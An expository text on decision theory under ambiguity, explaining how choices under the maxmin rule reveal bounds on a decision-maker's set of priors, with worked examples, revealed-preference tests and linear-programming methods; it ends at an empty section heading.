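A menu that offers both sides of a bet can test both endpoints. Suppose a bet costs q and pays 1 if the event occurs. The decision-maker may buy it, sell it short (take q now and pay 1 if the event occurs), or abstain. If utility is linear in money, buying is worth a − q, selling is worth q − b, and abstaining is worth 0.

| Choice | What it shows |
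|---|---|
| Buy | a ≥ q |
| Sell short | b ≤ q |
| Abstain | a ≤ q ≤ b |

Economists associate this result with Dow and Werlang's *Uncertainty Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Optimal Choice of Portfolio* (1992). An earlier version, *Uncertainty aversion and the optimal choice of portfolio* (1988), contrasts the range of prices at which an uncertainty-averse investor stays out of the market with the single price predicted by standard expected utility theory. The range widens as the investor becomes more averse to uncertainty.

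Dow and Werlang's investor has non-additive beliefs, meaning that the weights on an event and its complement may add up to less than one. Chateauneuf and Ventura (2009), in *The no-trade interval of Dow and Werlang*, restate Dow and Werlang's theorem in terms of priors. Under the original assumption about the weights, the investor values an asset at its lowest expected payoff over a set of priors, and so buys below that price and sells short above the highest expected payoff. In an example they take from Mukerji and Tallon, an asset pays 1 in a low state and 3 in a high state, and the probability of the high state ranges from 0.4 to 0.7. The lowest expected payoff is 1.8 and the highest is 2.4, and the investor does not trade at prices between them.

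If the investor abstains at a price of 2, an observer can infer only that the investor's interval of probabilities for the high state contains 0.5. A second abstention at a different price would rule out a single prior, as with the grower's sure payoffs.

The regulator's decision offers only half of this menu. Approving the technology amounts to selling 100 bets on an accident at 0.01 each, so it shows that b is at most 0.01. Refusing looks like abstaining, but it does not show that a is at most 0.01, because the regulator had no chance to buy the bets. To tell such a refusal from abstaining, an observer needs a record of the acts people turned down as well as the ones they chose.

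Risk aversion also makes an abstention harder to interpret. Dow and Werlang's investor starts from certain wealth and can trade any amount. As Epstein and Schneider (2010) explain in *Ambiguity and Asset Markets*, the effect of risk becomes negligible as the position shrinks towards zero, while the effect of ambiguity does not. An investor with a single prior would therefore buy at least a little whenever the price was below the expected payoff. But if the bet comes in only one large size, someone with a single prior of 0.5 might decline it at 0.45 out of risk aversion alone. Buying and selling still have the meanings in the table, because a risk-averse person needs better terms than a risk-neutral one to accept a bet.

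Epstein and Schneider also work out the case where an investor can choose the size of the position. The investor's best estimate of the asset's average return above the safe rate is m, but the true figure could be as much as x higher or lower. The worst case is m − x for an investor who buys and m + x for one who sells short. With logarithmic utility and a return variance of σ², the best long position is approximately (m − x)/σ² of wealth, provided m − x is positive.

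If the variance is 0.04 and the investor puts three quarters of their wealth into the asset, the observer can infer that m − x is exactly 3 per cent, which a fixed bet would not reveal. But the observer can't tell whether the investor is sure of a 3 per cent premium or expects 6 per cent and allows for an error of 3 percentage points. As with the insurance policies, the inference also depends on what the investor already holds. If the asset offsets a risk that the investor already bears, buying it can be worthwhile even when m − x is slightly negative, and an observer who did not know about the other holdings would overestimate m − x.

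Declining to trade over a range of prices is good evidence against a single prior but not strong evidence for the maxmin rule. Chateauneuf and Ventura prove that an investor with non-additive beliefs has a no-trade interval exactly when utility is concave and the weights on an event and its complement never add up to more than one. Some beliefs that meet the condition on weights cannot be represented by the lowest expected payoff over any set of priors. *Optimal Investment and Equilibrium Pricing under Ambiguity* (2022) also finds a no-trade region for ambiguity-averse investors who follow the α-maxmin rule.

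### Three states and a ratio of upper probabilities

With three states, a choice between two uncertain acts may reveal nothing about how likely either danger is. Suppose act F loses 100 in state D, act G loses 20 in state B, and there are no other gains or losses. The third state, N, is harmless under both acts. The lowest expected utility of F is −100 times the upper probability of D, and the lowest expected utility of G is −20 times the upper probability of B. Choosing G therefore shows only that

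upper probability of D ≥ one fifth of the upper probability of B.

A decision-maker with upper probabilities of 0.0001 for D and 0.0002 for B would choose G, and so would one with upper probabilities of 0.9 for both. The latter two can add up to more than one because they come from different priors in the set. The choice of G also does not show that D is more likely than B. With upper probabilities of 0.2 for D and 0.9 for B, F is worth −20 and G is worth −18, so the decision-maker still chooses G.

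Further choices between a loss in D and a loss in B would not show how large the upper probabilities of D and B are. If each prior in any set that fits the choices is replaced with a mixture that puts 1 per cent weight on that prior and 99 per cent on the certainty of N, both upper probabilities fall to a hundredth of what they were. Their ratio stays the same, so every choice between a loss in D and a loss in B stays the same too. *Preference Identification* (2018) argues that large but finite sets of comparisons generally do not approximate a preference closely, even when an infinite set would identify it perfectly. Here even an infinite set of these comparisons could not rule out tiny upper probabilities.

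A second choice, between G and a constant act, can bound the probabilities themselves. Suppose the decision-maker, having chosen G over F, would rather pay a sure 1 than accept G. Then 20 times the upper probability of B is at least 1, so that probability is at least 0.05. The choice of G over F implies that the upper probability of D is at least a fifth of B's, so it is at least 0.01. If the decision-maker accepts G instead, the upper probability of B is at most 0.05, but the upper probability of D could still be anything from 0 to 1, because B's could be 0.

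### States that the choice cannot alter

All these inequalities assume that the same prior set applies to every act on the menu. That is reasonable only if choosing an act does not change the probabilities of the states. Chateauneuf and Ventura include a similar requirement in their definitions, that the decision-maker is uncertain about which state is true but has no influence on it.

An observer can easily break this requirement by accident. Suppose the town can build a levee at a cost of 1, and the observer uses the states "flood" and "no flood". Building gives −101 in a flood and −1 otherwise, while not building gives −100 and 0. Not building is better in both states, so no prior set is consistent with a choice to build. But building may still be sensible, because the levee makes a flood less likely.

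The observer can repair the example by using the height of the river, which the levee leaves more or less unchanged:

| Act | River stays low | River tops the bank only | River tops the levee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the levee | −1 | −1 | −101 |
| Do not build | 0 | −100 | −100 |

The second column covers river heights that would flood the town without a levee but not with one. Choosing to build now shows that the upper probability of the river topping the bank, including heights that also top the levee, is at least 0.01 higher than the upper probability of it topping the levee.

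The regulator's case has the same difficulty if an accident could also come from elsewhere, perhaps from a neighbouring country that uses the technology. Let b₁ be the upper probability of an accident if the regulator approved, and b₂ the upper probability of one if the regulator refused. If an accident after a refusal also has utility −99, approval is worth 1 − 100b₁ and refusal is worth −99b₂. Refusal still shows that b₁ is at least 0.01. Approval shows only that 100b₁ is at most 1 + 99b₂, so if b₂ is 0.5, b₁ could be as high as 0.505. A regulator who approved might therefore have greatly feared an accident but thought that refusing would hardly help.

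Some decision theorists let the probabilities depend on the act instead. According to Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, Richard Jeffrey developed his theory of decision partly to handle cases in which states are not independent of acts. Titelbaum, in *Decision Theory*, describes this as an improvement on Leonard Savage's earlier theory. Under this approach, a maxmin decision-maker would have a separate prior set for each act and would compare the minimum expected utility of each act over its own set. An observer would then need to assume something about how the sets are related before combining evidence from different acts.

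Another solution keeps a single prior set and includes the effects of each act in the states. In *A Note on States and Acts*, Schipper gives an example with two actions, owning something or not owning it, each of which can yield 100 or 0. Each of the four states specifies what both actions would yield. For the regulator, the corresponding states are an accident either way, an accident only after approval, an accident only after refusal, and no accident either way. The regulator's decision cannot change which state is true, because each state already specifies the result of either decision.

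This approach needs many states. Three acts with two possible results each require eight states, and ten such acts require 1,024. The observer also never learns which state was true, since nobody sees what the rejected acts would have produced. The list of states may also have to grow if people later think of results that nobody had considered. Karni (2017) addresses this problem in *States of Nature and the Nature of States* with a procedure for expanding the state space.

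## When the value placed on outcomes is also unknown

The bounds so far depend on knowing how much the decision-maker values each outcome. In the earlier examples, the grower's utilities for crops were given and the buyers of securities were risk-neutral. More often an observer sees only amounts of money, harvests or casualties, and has to infer both the utilities and the priors. Caution then has two possible explanations. A buyer who spreads money evenly over the states may consider many priors, or may have a single prior and dislike risk.

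### How the revealed prior depends on utility

The *marginal utility* u′(x) is the extra utility that a little more money brings to someone who already has x. For a risk-averse buyer it falls as x rises, which makes the utility function *concave*. (It is constant for a risk-neutral buyer, who counts as a borderline case here.)

One unit of money buys 1/pₛ contracts for state s, and under a prior π each contract adds πₛ · u′(xₛ) to expected utility. If the buyer has made a best purchase, with a positive payoff in every state, then under some minimizing prior the last unit of money must add the same amount in each state. Otherwise the buyer could do better by moving money from one state to another. So πₛ · u′(xₛ)/pₛ is the same for all states, which means that

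πₛ is proportional to pₛ / u′(xₛ).

With linear utility, the marginal utilities are all equal and π equals the normalized prices, as in Theorem 2 of Chambers, Echenique and Saito. With any other utility function, the observer has to correct each price for the size of the payoff, and the correction depends on the unobserved utility function.

### One record, several priors or one

A buyer makes two purchases in a world with two states. At prices (0.6, 0.4), the buyer picks (4, 9), which pays 4 in state 1 and 9 in state 2. At prices (0.4, 0.6), the buyer picks (9, 4). Each purchase costs 6. Since (4, 9) pays less in state 1, its minimizing prior is the one in the prior set that gives state 1 the highest probability. The minimizing prior of (9, 4) gives state 1 the lowest probability.

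If utility is linear, these probabilities equal the prices, so the interval runs from 0.4 to 0.6. If utility is the square root of money, marginal utility is proportional to 1/√x, and the formula multiplies each price by the square root of the payoff. For (4, 9) this gives 0.6 × 2 and 0.4 × 3, both 1.2, so the upper probability is 0.5. The same calculation gives a lower probability of 0.5, so the buyer has a single prior. If utility is logarithmic, marginal utility is 1/x, and the formula gives 2.4 and 3.6. The lower probability would then be 0.6, above the upper probability of 0.4, so no prior set fits.

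These three functions belong to the *constant relative risk aversion* family, in which marginal utility is x to the power −γ and a larger γ means more risk aversion.

| γ | Upper probability of state 1, from (4, 9) | Lower probability, from (9, 4) | Prior set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 0.5 (square root) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 only |
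| 1 (logarithmic) | 0.4 | 0.6 | none |

In general, the *odds* of state 1, its probability divided by that of state 2, are 1.5 to the power 1 − 2γ at the upper end and the reciprocal at the lower end. The lower end is no higher than the upper end only if γ is at most 0.5. Negative values of γ don't fit the choices either, since someone who enjoys risk would move along the budget from (4, 9) towards a larger gamble or a sure payoff.

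So the record is compatible with values of γ from 0 to 0.5, each with its own prior set. Ambiguity and risk aversion both discourage the buyer from betting heavily on the cheaper state, so the more of the buyer's caution we attribute to risk aversion, the less we can attribute to ambiguity. Logarithmic utility implies too much caution. With that utility and a prior of 0.5, the buyer would have chosen (5, 7.5) at the first prices, a smaller bet than the observed (4, 9), and adding priors on both sides of 0.5 could not make the bet larger.

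Chambers and colleagues prove that if the observer may assume a single prior, a record that fits the family with γ between 0 and 1 determines both γ and the prior, apart from degenerate cases. Here both would be 0.5. Allowing the maxmin rule replaces this one answer with a continuum, and the two purchases give no reason to prefer either end.

Evidence about risk can help. Suppose the same buyer also buys contracts on a fair coin, where the heads contract costs 0.55 and the tails contract 0.45, and takes 4 on heads and 9 on tails. Then marginal utility at 4 is 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, times marginal utility at 9. Putting this ratio into the formula gives an interval from about 0.45 to 0.55. This works because the coin bets involve no ambiguity, but the observer has to assume that the buyer values money the same way in both settings.

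### The largest set still holds for a risk-averse buyer

One of the bounds from known prices does not require linear utility. The largest set, L, contains the priors under which each chosen act has an expected payoff at least as high as its cost. If a prior set fits the record with some concave utility function, it lies inside L, whatever the number of states.

To prove this, let π be any prior in the buyer's set. The buyer could have had a sure payoff equal to the cost of xᵏ, so the expected utility of xᵏ under π is at least the utility of that sure payoff. A risk-averse person never prefers a gamble to receiving its expected payoff for certain. The expected payoff of xᵏ under π is therefore at least its cost, which is the inequality that defines L.

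In the two-purchase example, L is the interval from 0.4 to 0.6, and all the sets in the table lie inside it. In the earlier three-state example, a risk-averse maxmin buyer still cannot have a prior in which the probabilities of states 1 and 3 differ by more than 0.3.

When utility is unknown, the prior set need not contain the smallest set found under linear utility. Under linear utility, every observed price must belong to the prior set, but a buyer with square-root utility and the single prior 0.5 buys at prices of 0.4 and 0.6 without considering either as a probability. If utility is smooth, the sets that fit the two purchases are the intervals centred on 0.5 that lie within L. If utility may have kinks, where marginal utility drops suddenly, every interval within L fits. The sets {0.45} and {0.55} then both fit, and because they are disjoint, the identified collection has no smallest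 set.

Kinks in utility also weaken the evidence from constant acts. A risk-neutral buyer who takes a sure payoff at prices of both 0.35 and 0.65 must have more than one prior. But suppose the sure payoff is 5 both times, and marginal utility is 3 below 5 and 1 above it. With a prior of 0.5, moving one unit of spending from the more expensive state to the cheaper one loses 0.5 × 3/0.65, or about 2.3, in expected utility and gains only 0.5/0.35, or about 1.4. This buyer therefore takes the sure payoff at both prices with only one prior. This explanation is less plausible if the buyer takes many different sure payoffs, because utility then needs a kink at each of them, but a finite record of constant acts can't rule it out.

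### An exact test with two states

Membership of L is only a necessary condition, so a record may pass this test even though no risk-averse maxmin buyer could produce it. For two states, Theorem 4 in Chambers and colleagues gives a necessary and sufficient condition. The theorem assumes that utility is concave, with no other restriction on its shape, and that every prior gives both states a positive probability.

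The condition eliminates everything the observer cannot see. By the formula above, the marginal utility of a payoff equals its price divided by its probability, times a number that is the same for both payoffs in a purchase. Concavity means a higher payoff never has a higher marginal utility than a lower one. The test follows from these two facts.

1. List pairs of observed payoffs, from any purchases and states, with the higher payoff first in each pair.
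2. Make sure that each purchase supplies as many first payoffs as second payoffs. The unknown number attached to each purchase then cancels when one multiplies the inequalities together.
3. Count the state 1 payoffs. Those from purchases that pay less in state 1 must come second at least as often as first. Those from purchases that pay more in state 1 must come first more often than second, by exactly the same margin (which may be zero). What remains of the probabilities is then the lower odds of state 1 divided by the upper odds, to some power, and this is at most one. Constant acts enter the count in a slightly more complicated way, since every prior in the set is a minimizing prior for them.
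4. For each pair, divide the price of the first payoff by the price of the second, and multiply these ratios together. The product must not exceed one.

The record fits exactly when every list that satisfies the first three steps also passes the fourth. The purchases (4, 9) and (9, 4) pass because the price was 0.4 whenever the buyer bought 9 and 0.6 whenever the buyer bought 4, so all the ratios are below one.

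The following record fails the test. A buyer takes (2, 8) when both contracts cost 1, and (6, 7) when the contract for state 1 costs 2 and the other costs 1. These purchases don't obviously contradict each other, because (6, 7) would have cost 13 the first time, when the buyer had only 10 to spend. Pairing the 6 with the 2, and the 8 with the 7, gives an admissible list, because each purchase supplies one first payoff and one second payoff, both purchases pay less in state 1, and their state 1 payoffs come first once and second once. The price ratios are 2 and 1. Their product is 2, so no concave utility function and prior set can together explain the record.

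Both purchases have the same minimizing prior. Because of concavity, an extra contract for state 1 can't be worth relatively more at (6, 7) than at (2, 8), yet its relative price is twice as high there.

Echenique and Saito give a stronger axiom for a buyer with a single prior. It applies the same product test to every balanced list in which state 1 payoffs come first as often as second, whichever kind of purchase they come from. When utility can be any concave function, a record is evidence of several priors only if it passes the maxmin test and fails this one. Constant acts alone can't provide this evidence, because of the kinks described above. An experimenter also needs other purchases that limit how quickly marginal utility can fall.

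The axiom shows only whether the choices fit the model, but the same reasoning can also produce a prior set. Taking logarithms turns the products of prices, probabilities and marginal utilities into sums, so the conditions become linear inequalities, which a computer solves quickly. Chambers and colleagues use linearized inequalities to apply the test to an experiment, and few subjects pass. A solution contains odds for both ends of an interval, so it gives one prior set that fits, together with one utility function. The identified collection may contain many other prior sets.

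### More than two states

With three or more states, it is no longer enough to know which state pays less. The minimizing prior depends on the utilities of all the payoffs, so the observer has to find a separate prior πᵏ for each purchase. These priors and the utility function must satisfy two kinds of condition. Each πᵏ must be proportional to pᵏₛ/u′(xᵏₛ), as before, and it must be a minimizing prior for its own purchase:

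Σₛ πᵏₛ · u(xᵏₛ) ≤ Σₛ πˡₛ · u(xᵏₛ) for every pair of purchases k and l.

If the conditions hold with a concave u, the convex hull of the πᵏ is a prior set that fits the choices, by the same argument as for Theorem 2. When u is linear, the πᵏ are the normalized prices and the inequality is the same as in that theorem.

The inequality is hard to check computationally because it multiplies unknown probabilities by unknown utilities. *Ambiguity revealed* (Bayer, Bose and colleagues, 2013) derives a system of inequalities that gives necessary and sufficient conditions for two broad theories of choice under ambiguity, one of which includes the maxmin rule as a special case. These conditions assume concave utility and linear budgets but are not limited to two states. Polemarchakis, Selden and Song (2017), in *The identification of attitudes towards ambiguity and risk from asset demand*, add that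 the method needs a complete market, where the buyer can insure against every state, and beliefs that stay the same across observations.

Chambers and colleagues report that Bayer and colleagues solve their system by a *grid search*, in which the computer tries priors from a finite list. Once the priors are fixed, the remaining conditions are linear in the utilities. If some combination works, the observer has a prior set that fits, but if none does, a finer grid might still find one. For example, a grid with steps of one third contains only two priors that give both states a positive probability, 1/3 and 2/3. Neither lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so the search would reject the record of two purchases (4, 9) and (9, 4), although infinitely many intervals fit it. A finer grid solves the problem here, but the number of grid points grows very quickly with the number of states, and no grid makes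 a rejection conclusive by itself.

### Dropping risk aversion

All these methods assume concave utility, so a buyer who follows the maxmin rule but likes risk might fail them. *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty* (Polisson, Quah and Renou, 2017) avoids this assumption with the lattice method, which requires only that utility be continuous and increasing and also allows nonlinear budgets.

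The observer lists zero and every payoff the buyer chose in any state. The acts built from these payoffs form a grid of points. The observer then looks for utilities for the listed payoffs that make each chosen act at least as good as every affordable grid point, and strictly better than those that would have left money over. If such utilities exist, a theorem guarantees that the observer can extend them to a utility function for all amounts of money that still fits the record. The proof works by rounding every payoff down to the nearest one on the list. Rounding down turns any affordable act into an affordable grid point, so a function that rises only at the listed payoffs would make the chosen acts best. The rest of the proof smooths out the steps in this function.

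For expected utility with known probabilities, this leads to linear inequalities. For the maxmin rule, the unknown probabilities again multiply the unknown utilities. In the 2015 version of their paper, Polisson, Quah and Renou note that an algorithm can always decide such a system in a finite number of steps, but that the test is practical mainly when there are only two states. A solution includes the probabilities, so it gives a prior set as well as showing that the choices are consistent with the rule.

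Choices reveal much less in this more general setting. For the purchases (4, 9) and (9, 4), the list of payoffs is 0, 4 and 9. At the first prices, the only affordable alternative on the grid that pays more than (4, 9) in some state is (9, 0). At the second prices, the only one that pays more than (9, 4) in some state is (0, 9). If the three payoffs have utilities of 0, 0.95 and 1, a buyer who is sure that state 1 has probability 0.9 values (4, 9) at 0.955 and (9, 0) at 0.9, and prefers (9, 4) to (0, 9) by an even wider margin. So the single prior 0.9 fits, as does every interval that excludes 0 and 1 if the utility of 4 is close enough to that of 9. Without the assumption of risk aversion, the purchases therefore reveal practically nothing about beliefs, whereas with it they confined the prior set to the range from 0.4 to 0.6.

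The record that failed the two-state axiom passes here too. With a probability of 0.4 for state 1, and utilities of 0, 1, 10, 10.1 and 10.2 for payoffs of 0, 2, 6, 7 and 8, the points (2, 8) and (6, 7) are each the best affordable point on the grid. This utility function is far from concave, since it rises much faster between 2 and 6 than below 2. A person who needs 6 to pay a debt might well have such a function, but it is a peculiar assumption for small stakes in a laboratory.

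### Newer tests

Demuynck and Staner developed their test for the Choquet model with ambiguity aversion. A person in the Choquet model attaches non-additive weights to events, as Dow and Werlang's investor does. The ambiguity-averse version is a special case of the maxmin rule in which limits on the probabilities of events fully describe the prior set. This restriction has no effect with two states, because limits on the probability of one state can describe any interval. With three states, it excludes some prior sets. The largest set in the earlier three-state example is excluded because it limits the difference between two probabilities, which is not a limit on the probability of any event.

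The test assumes no particular form of utility, and it stays fast with many observations as long as there are not too many states. That makes it suitable for experiments in which each subject makes dozens of choices.

Dembo and colleagues limit the number of unknowns in a different way. Their subjects know the probability of one state and nothing distinguishes the other two, so the only number to find is α, the weight that the α-maxmin rule gives to the worst case. For each value of α, the test fixes the weights on the better and the worse of the two uncertain payoffs and leaves the utility function unrestricted. When α is at least one half, it corresponds to a maxmin prior set in which the probability of each uncertain state runs from (1 − α) × 2/3 to α × 2/3, as in the earlier example with a weight of three quarters. The best-fitting α therefore gives an estimate of the set, but only because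 symmetry and the known probability have already ruled out nearly all other sets.

Dembo and colleagues do not offer a comparable test for the smooth ambiguity model, in which a person averages over priors instead of taking the worst one. In that model, the parameter for ambiguity aversion and the scale of utility enter only as a product, so an observer can't infer them separately from choices without fixing the scale by convention. The maxmin rule is easier to handle because multiplying all utilities by the same positive number never changes which prior is worst.

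### When demand data do identify beliefs

An observer can learn more from a whole demand function, which gives a person's purchases at every price and level of wealth in some range. If utility is smooth, three points on such a function can be enough to find one end of a two-state interval.

Suppose a buyer picks (4, 9), (9, 16) and (4, 16) on three occasions, when the contract for state 1 costs 2.25, 2 and 3 times as much as the contract for state 2. All three acts pay less in state 1, so the upper probability of state 1 applies to each. The relative price equals the upper odds of state 1 times the ratio of the marginal utilities in the two states. Multiplying the relative prices for (4, 9) and (9, 16) and dividing by the one for (4, 16) cancels every marginal utility and leaves the upper odds. These are (2.25 × 2)/3 = 1.5, so the upper probability is 0.6. The observer needs to know nothing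 about utility except that it is smooth. An experimenter sets prices, not purchases, and is unlikely to observe three choices with payoffs that match in this way, but a complete demand function over a wide enough range contains many such triples.

In *The identification of beliefs from asset demand*, Kubler and Polemarchakis (2015) study a harder problem for a person with a single prior. The person consumes now, buys assets, and later consumes what the assets pay plus any other income. The observer sees the demand function near one point, but doesn't know the person's utility, probabilities, later income, beliefs about asset payoffs, or even the number of states.

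Kubler and Polemarchakis first recover utility from present consumption, which is certain. At an optimal purchase, the price of an asset times the marginal utility of present consumption equals the expected benefit of holding a little more of the asset. That benefit depends only on the portfolio. If a person holds the same portfolio when the asset costs 1 and they consume 4 now, and when it costs 1.5 and they consume 9 now, then marginal utility at 4 is 1.5 times marginal utility at 9. For the buyer of (4, 9) and (9, 4), this step would identify 0.5 as the single prior, provided utility is smooth. It should also work for a maxmin buyer whose portfolio has only one minimizing prior, because that prior stays the same as long as the portfolio does. To extend the utility function beyond the observed range, Kubler and Polemarchakis assume that it is analytic, which means that its behaviour near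 one point determines it everywhere.

The second step recovers beliefs. In each state, the person's utility is a function of the portfolio. Kubler and Polemarchakis prove that demand identifies beliefs exactly when these functions and a constant are linearly independent, meaning that no weighted combination of them cancels out. If some combination does cancel, shifting the probabilities slightly in those proportions and adjusting the person's patience to compensate leaves demand unchanged.

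Failures of this condition are not exotic:

- An investor with logarithmic utility, one risky asset and no later income invests a fixed fraction of wealth in the asset, whatever they believe about its payoff.
- For an investor with constant absolute risk aversion, who has uncertain later income and can trade only a riskless asset, demand depends on beliefs through a single average. Many different probabilities give the same average.
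- With quadratic utility only the means, variances and covariances of the payoffs matter, so demand reveals nothing else about their distribution.

If a riskless asset is available, it is enough that marginal utility grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Logarithmic utility has this property, so adding a riskless asset solves the problem in the first example.

A finite set of observations does not give a full demand function, and Kübler and Polemarchakis (2017) state in *Supplement to "The Identification of Beliefs from Asset Demand"* that it cannot identify beliefs. They prove that if the conditions for identification hold and the candidate utilities and beliefs stay within bounds, those that fit the observations converge to the true ones as the observations fill up a region of prices and wealth.

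These results assume that the person has a single prior, and they can mislead when applied to someone who doesn't. Polemarchakis and colleagues give two examples in which demand does not come from expected utility, but the standard procedure still produces a natural utility function that fails to generate the observed demand. They therefore recommend testing the model before using it to recover anything. A test may not be enough for a maxmin buyer if the data are one-sided. A maxmin buyer who buys only acts that pay less in state 1 behaves like a person whose single prior gives state 1 its upper probability. The model would pass the test, and the observer would recover that probability correctly but mistake it for the buyer's whole belief.

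### Stakes that differ between states

Every method above assumes that a given payoff has the same utility in every state, which is often doubtful. Money may be worth more to a grower in a dry summer, when food is expensive, and a regulator may regard a death from a new technology as worse than a death from an old one. Karni, Schmeidler and Vind studied such *state-dependent* preferences in 1983.

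If a person has a single prior, no choice between acts can separate how much outcomes matter in a state from the state's probability. A grower who gives a dry summer probability 0.5, and values money equally in both states, ranks acts by the sum of their utilities in the two states. A grower who gives it probability 1/3, but values money twice as much in a dry summer, gives both states a weight of 2/3. The two growers therefore rank acts the same way, and even a complete demand function would not distinguish them.

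With several priors, the same exchange works whenever there is a state in which all the acts have the same outcome. Suppose a hospital has room to store either antidotes or extra blood. Storing antidotes leaves a loss of 40 if there is a train crash, and storing blood leaves a loss of 100 if there is a chemical leak. If neither happens, both have a utility of 0. With these utilities, choosing the antidotes shows that the upper probability of a leak is at least 0.4 times that of a crash. But if the hospital regards harm from a leak as ten times worse than the observer assumed, one can divide the probability of a leak by ten in every prior and add the remainder to the state in which neither event happens. Each act keeps the same expected utility under each prior, so the minimums and choices stay the same. The observer therefore can't tell from the choices whether the hospital thinks a leak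 is fairly likely or just considers it especially bad.

Without such a neutral state, having several priors can make the stakes easier to detect. The risk-neutral maxmin grower bought equal payoffs over a range of prices because the worst prior changes at the point where both summers are equally good. If money counted double in a dry summer, that point would move, and over a range of prices the grower would buy two wet-summer contracts for every dry-summer contract. So if a grower keeps to equal payoffs at many prices and levels of wealth, that is some evidence that money counts equally in both states. The choices of someone with a single prior and smooth utility don't provide this evidence, because there is no such point. To find the point, the observer needs choices on both sides of it, which a decision to approve or refuse a single project never provides.

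## Computing the bounds and how many choices it takes to narrow them

If the observer knows the utilities, a computer can find the bounds quickly by solving *linear programs*. A linear program maximizes or minimizes a weighted sum of unknowns, subject to limits on other weighted sums of those unknowns. Standard software handles thousands of unknowns.

### Fixed menus

Take a record of choices from fixed menus, like the grower's. Each act f in the record gets its own unknown prior πᶠ, which will serve as its minimizing prior. If f also stands for the list of the act's utilities, there are two kinds of constraint:

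- πᶠ · f ≤ πᵍ · f for every pair of acts f and g. This makes πᶠ the worst of the listed priors for f.
- πᶠ · f ≥ πᵍ · g whenever the decision-maker chose f from a menu that contained g.

The utilities are known numbers, so all the constraints are linear. (The tests in the previous section were harder because the utilities were unknown too.) If the constraints have a solution, the convex hull of the priors πᶠ is a prior set that fits the record. Conversely, any prior set that fits gives a solution, because it contains a minimizing prior for each act. The test is therefore exact for any number of states.

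The same constraints give bounds on the upper probability of a dry summer. To find the highest possible value, the observer adds one more unknown prior and requires each act's expected utility under it to be at least as high as under the act's own prior. The program then maximizes the probability that the extra prior gives to a dry summer. To find the lowest possible value, the program minimizes the largest probability that any of the listed priors gives to a dry summer. For the grower's choices in the earlier sections, these bounds match those calculated by hand.

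With twenty acts and three states, there are 60 unknown probabilities and a few hundred constraints, so computing time is not a problem.

### Cutting away half-spaces

People often choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a brake pedal. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) infer prior sets from such actions in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*. In inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, researchers try to work out people's aims from their behaviour. In the simplest version of the paper's model, a person picks an action and bears a cost that depends on which of finitely many states occurs. The person minimizes the highest expected cost over a set of priors. This is the maxmin rule with costs as negative utilities. Singh and colleagues call it a coherent risk measure, a term from finance.

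If the observer knows the costs, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with the set of all priors.
2. For an observed action, find the candidate priors, which are those under which no small change in the action would lower its expected cost.
3. Solve a linear program to find the highest expected cost that the action has under any candidate. Call this τ.
4. Discard every prior under which the action's expected cost is above τ.
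5. Repeat for the next action.

The priors that satisfy the limit in step 4 lie in a *half-space*, the region on one side of a flat surface. The algorithm keeps only the part of the current set inside that half-space.

This cut never removes a prior that belongs to the person's set. The set must contain a prior that is worst for the chosen action and under which no small change to the action would help, since otherwise the person could have done better by changing the action slightly. The observer doesn't know which candidate it is, but the action's expected cost under it is at most τ. No other prior in the set gives the action a higher expected cost, so the cut keeps the whole set.

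Suppose the grower must decide how much water to store for a field that will need 0 units in a wet summer, 5 in a mixed one and 10 in a dry one. The cost is the square of the gap between the amount stored and the amount needed. The grower stores 4 units, so the costs are 16, 1 and 36. Under any given prior, a small change in the amount stored would lower the expected cost unless the expected need is exactly 4. Among the priors with that expected need, the expected cost is highest when a wet summer has probability 0.6 and a dry one 0.4, which gives τ = 24. The cut removes about a fifth of the triangle of priors, including every prior that gives a dry summer a probability above 0.66.

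The grower has a second field, which needs 10 units in a dry summer and none otherwise, and stores 3 units for it. Now only priors that give a dry summer probability 0.3 are candidates. They all give the same expected cost, 21, and the cut removes every prior that gives a dry summer a higher probability. Since one of the candidates must belong to the grower's set, the upper probability of a dry summer is exactly 0.3.

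Singh and colleagues point out that the linear program can search only the priors that earlier cuts have left, which makes later cuts tighter. The observer can also recompute cuts from old data this way. With the probability of a dry summer now at most 0.3, τ for the first field falls from 24 to 19, and the new cut removes some priors that both earlier cuts had left.

The second field gave an exact answer because all the candidates gave the same value for the one probability that mattered. In general, an action with several adjustable parts gives several conditions on the candidates, and enough conditions leave only one candidate. In a market with unlimited short sales, the normalized prices are the only candidate, and each cut is one of the inequalities that define the largest set. When there is only one candidate, the observer knows that it belongs to the person's set, so a record of such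 actions gives an inner bound too, though Singh and colleagues compute only the outer bound.

They illustrate the algorithm with a simulated decision-maker who faces three states and whose prior set they generated at random. Each situation consists of ten numbers and each action of five, and the costs are quadratic. After about 20 sampled situations, the outer bound was close to the true set. Predictions improved even faster, and the error on 30 new decisions was already small after 10 observations. This was a favourable case because the decision-maker never made a mistake and because the five parts of an action usually determine a prior over three states, which has only two free numbers.

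If the costs are also unknown, Singh and colleagues treat them as weighted sums of known features, such as speed or distance, with unknown weights. Multiplying the weights by the probabilities would make the program nonlinear, so they treat each product as a separate unknown. The program is then linear, but it no longer requires all the products to come from one list of weights and one list of probabilities, so the bounds may be looser than necessary. In a simulation with three features and 200 observed actions, the estimated weights clustered near the true ones.

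### Correct predictions from the wrong set

Singh and colleagues prove that their algorithm's predictions converge. Suppose the costs are strictly convex in the action, and the observed situations eventually come arbitrarily close to every situation in some region. Then the set that remains in the limit predicts the same action as the true set in every situation in that region. The two sets may still differ, and Singh and colleagues say explicitly that the algorithm is not guaranteed to recover the true one.

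The grower's second field shows how the sets can differ. Suppose the observer sees the grower store water for many such fields, which need k units in a dry summer and none otherwise, with a different k each time. If the upper probability of a dry summer is 0.3, the grower always stores 0.3k, whether the lower probability is 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The algorithm would arrive at the interval from 0 to 0.3 and correctly predict every decision about these fields. But it might mispredict whether the grower would take a bet on a dry summer, because the grower's valuation of that bet depends on the lower probability.

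An observer who wants to predict more decisions of the same kind can therefore stop much earlier than one who wants to know what the person believes. If the costs are not convex, the outer bound still holds, but Singh and colleagues leave open when the predictions converge.

### Choosing one function that fits

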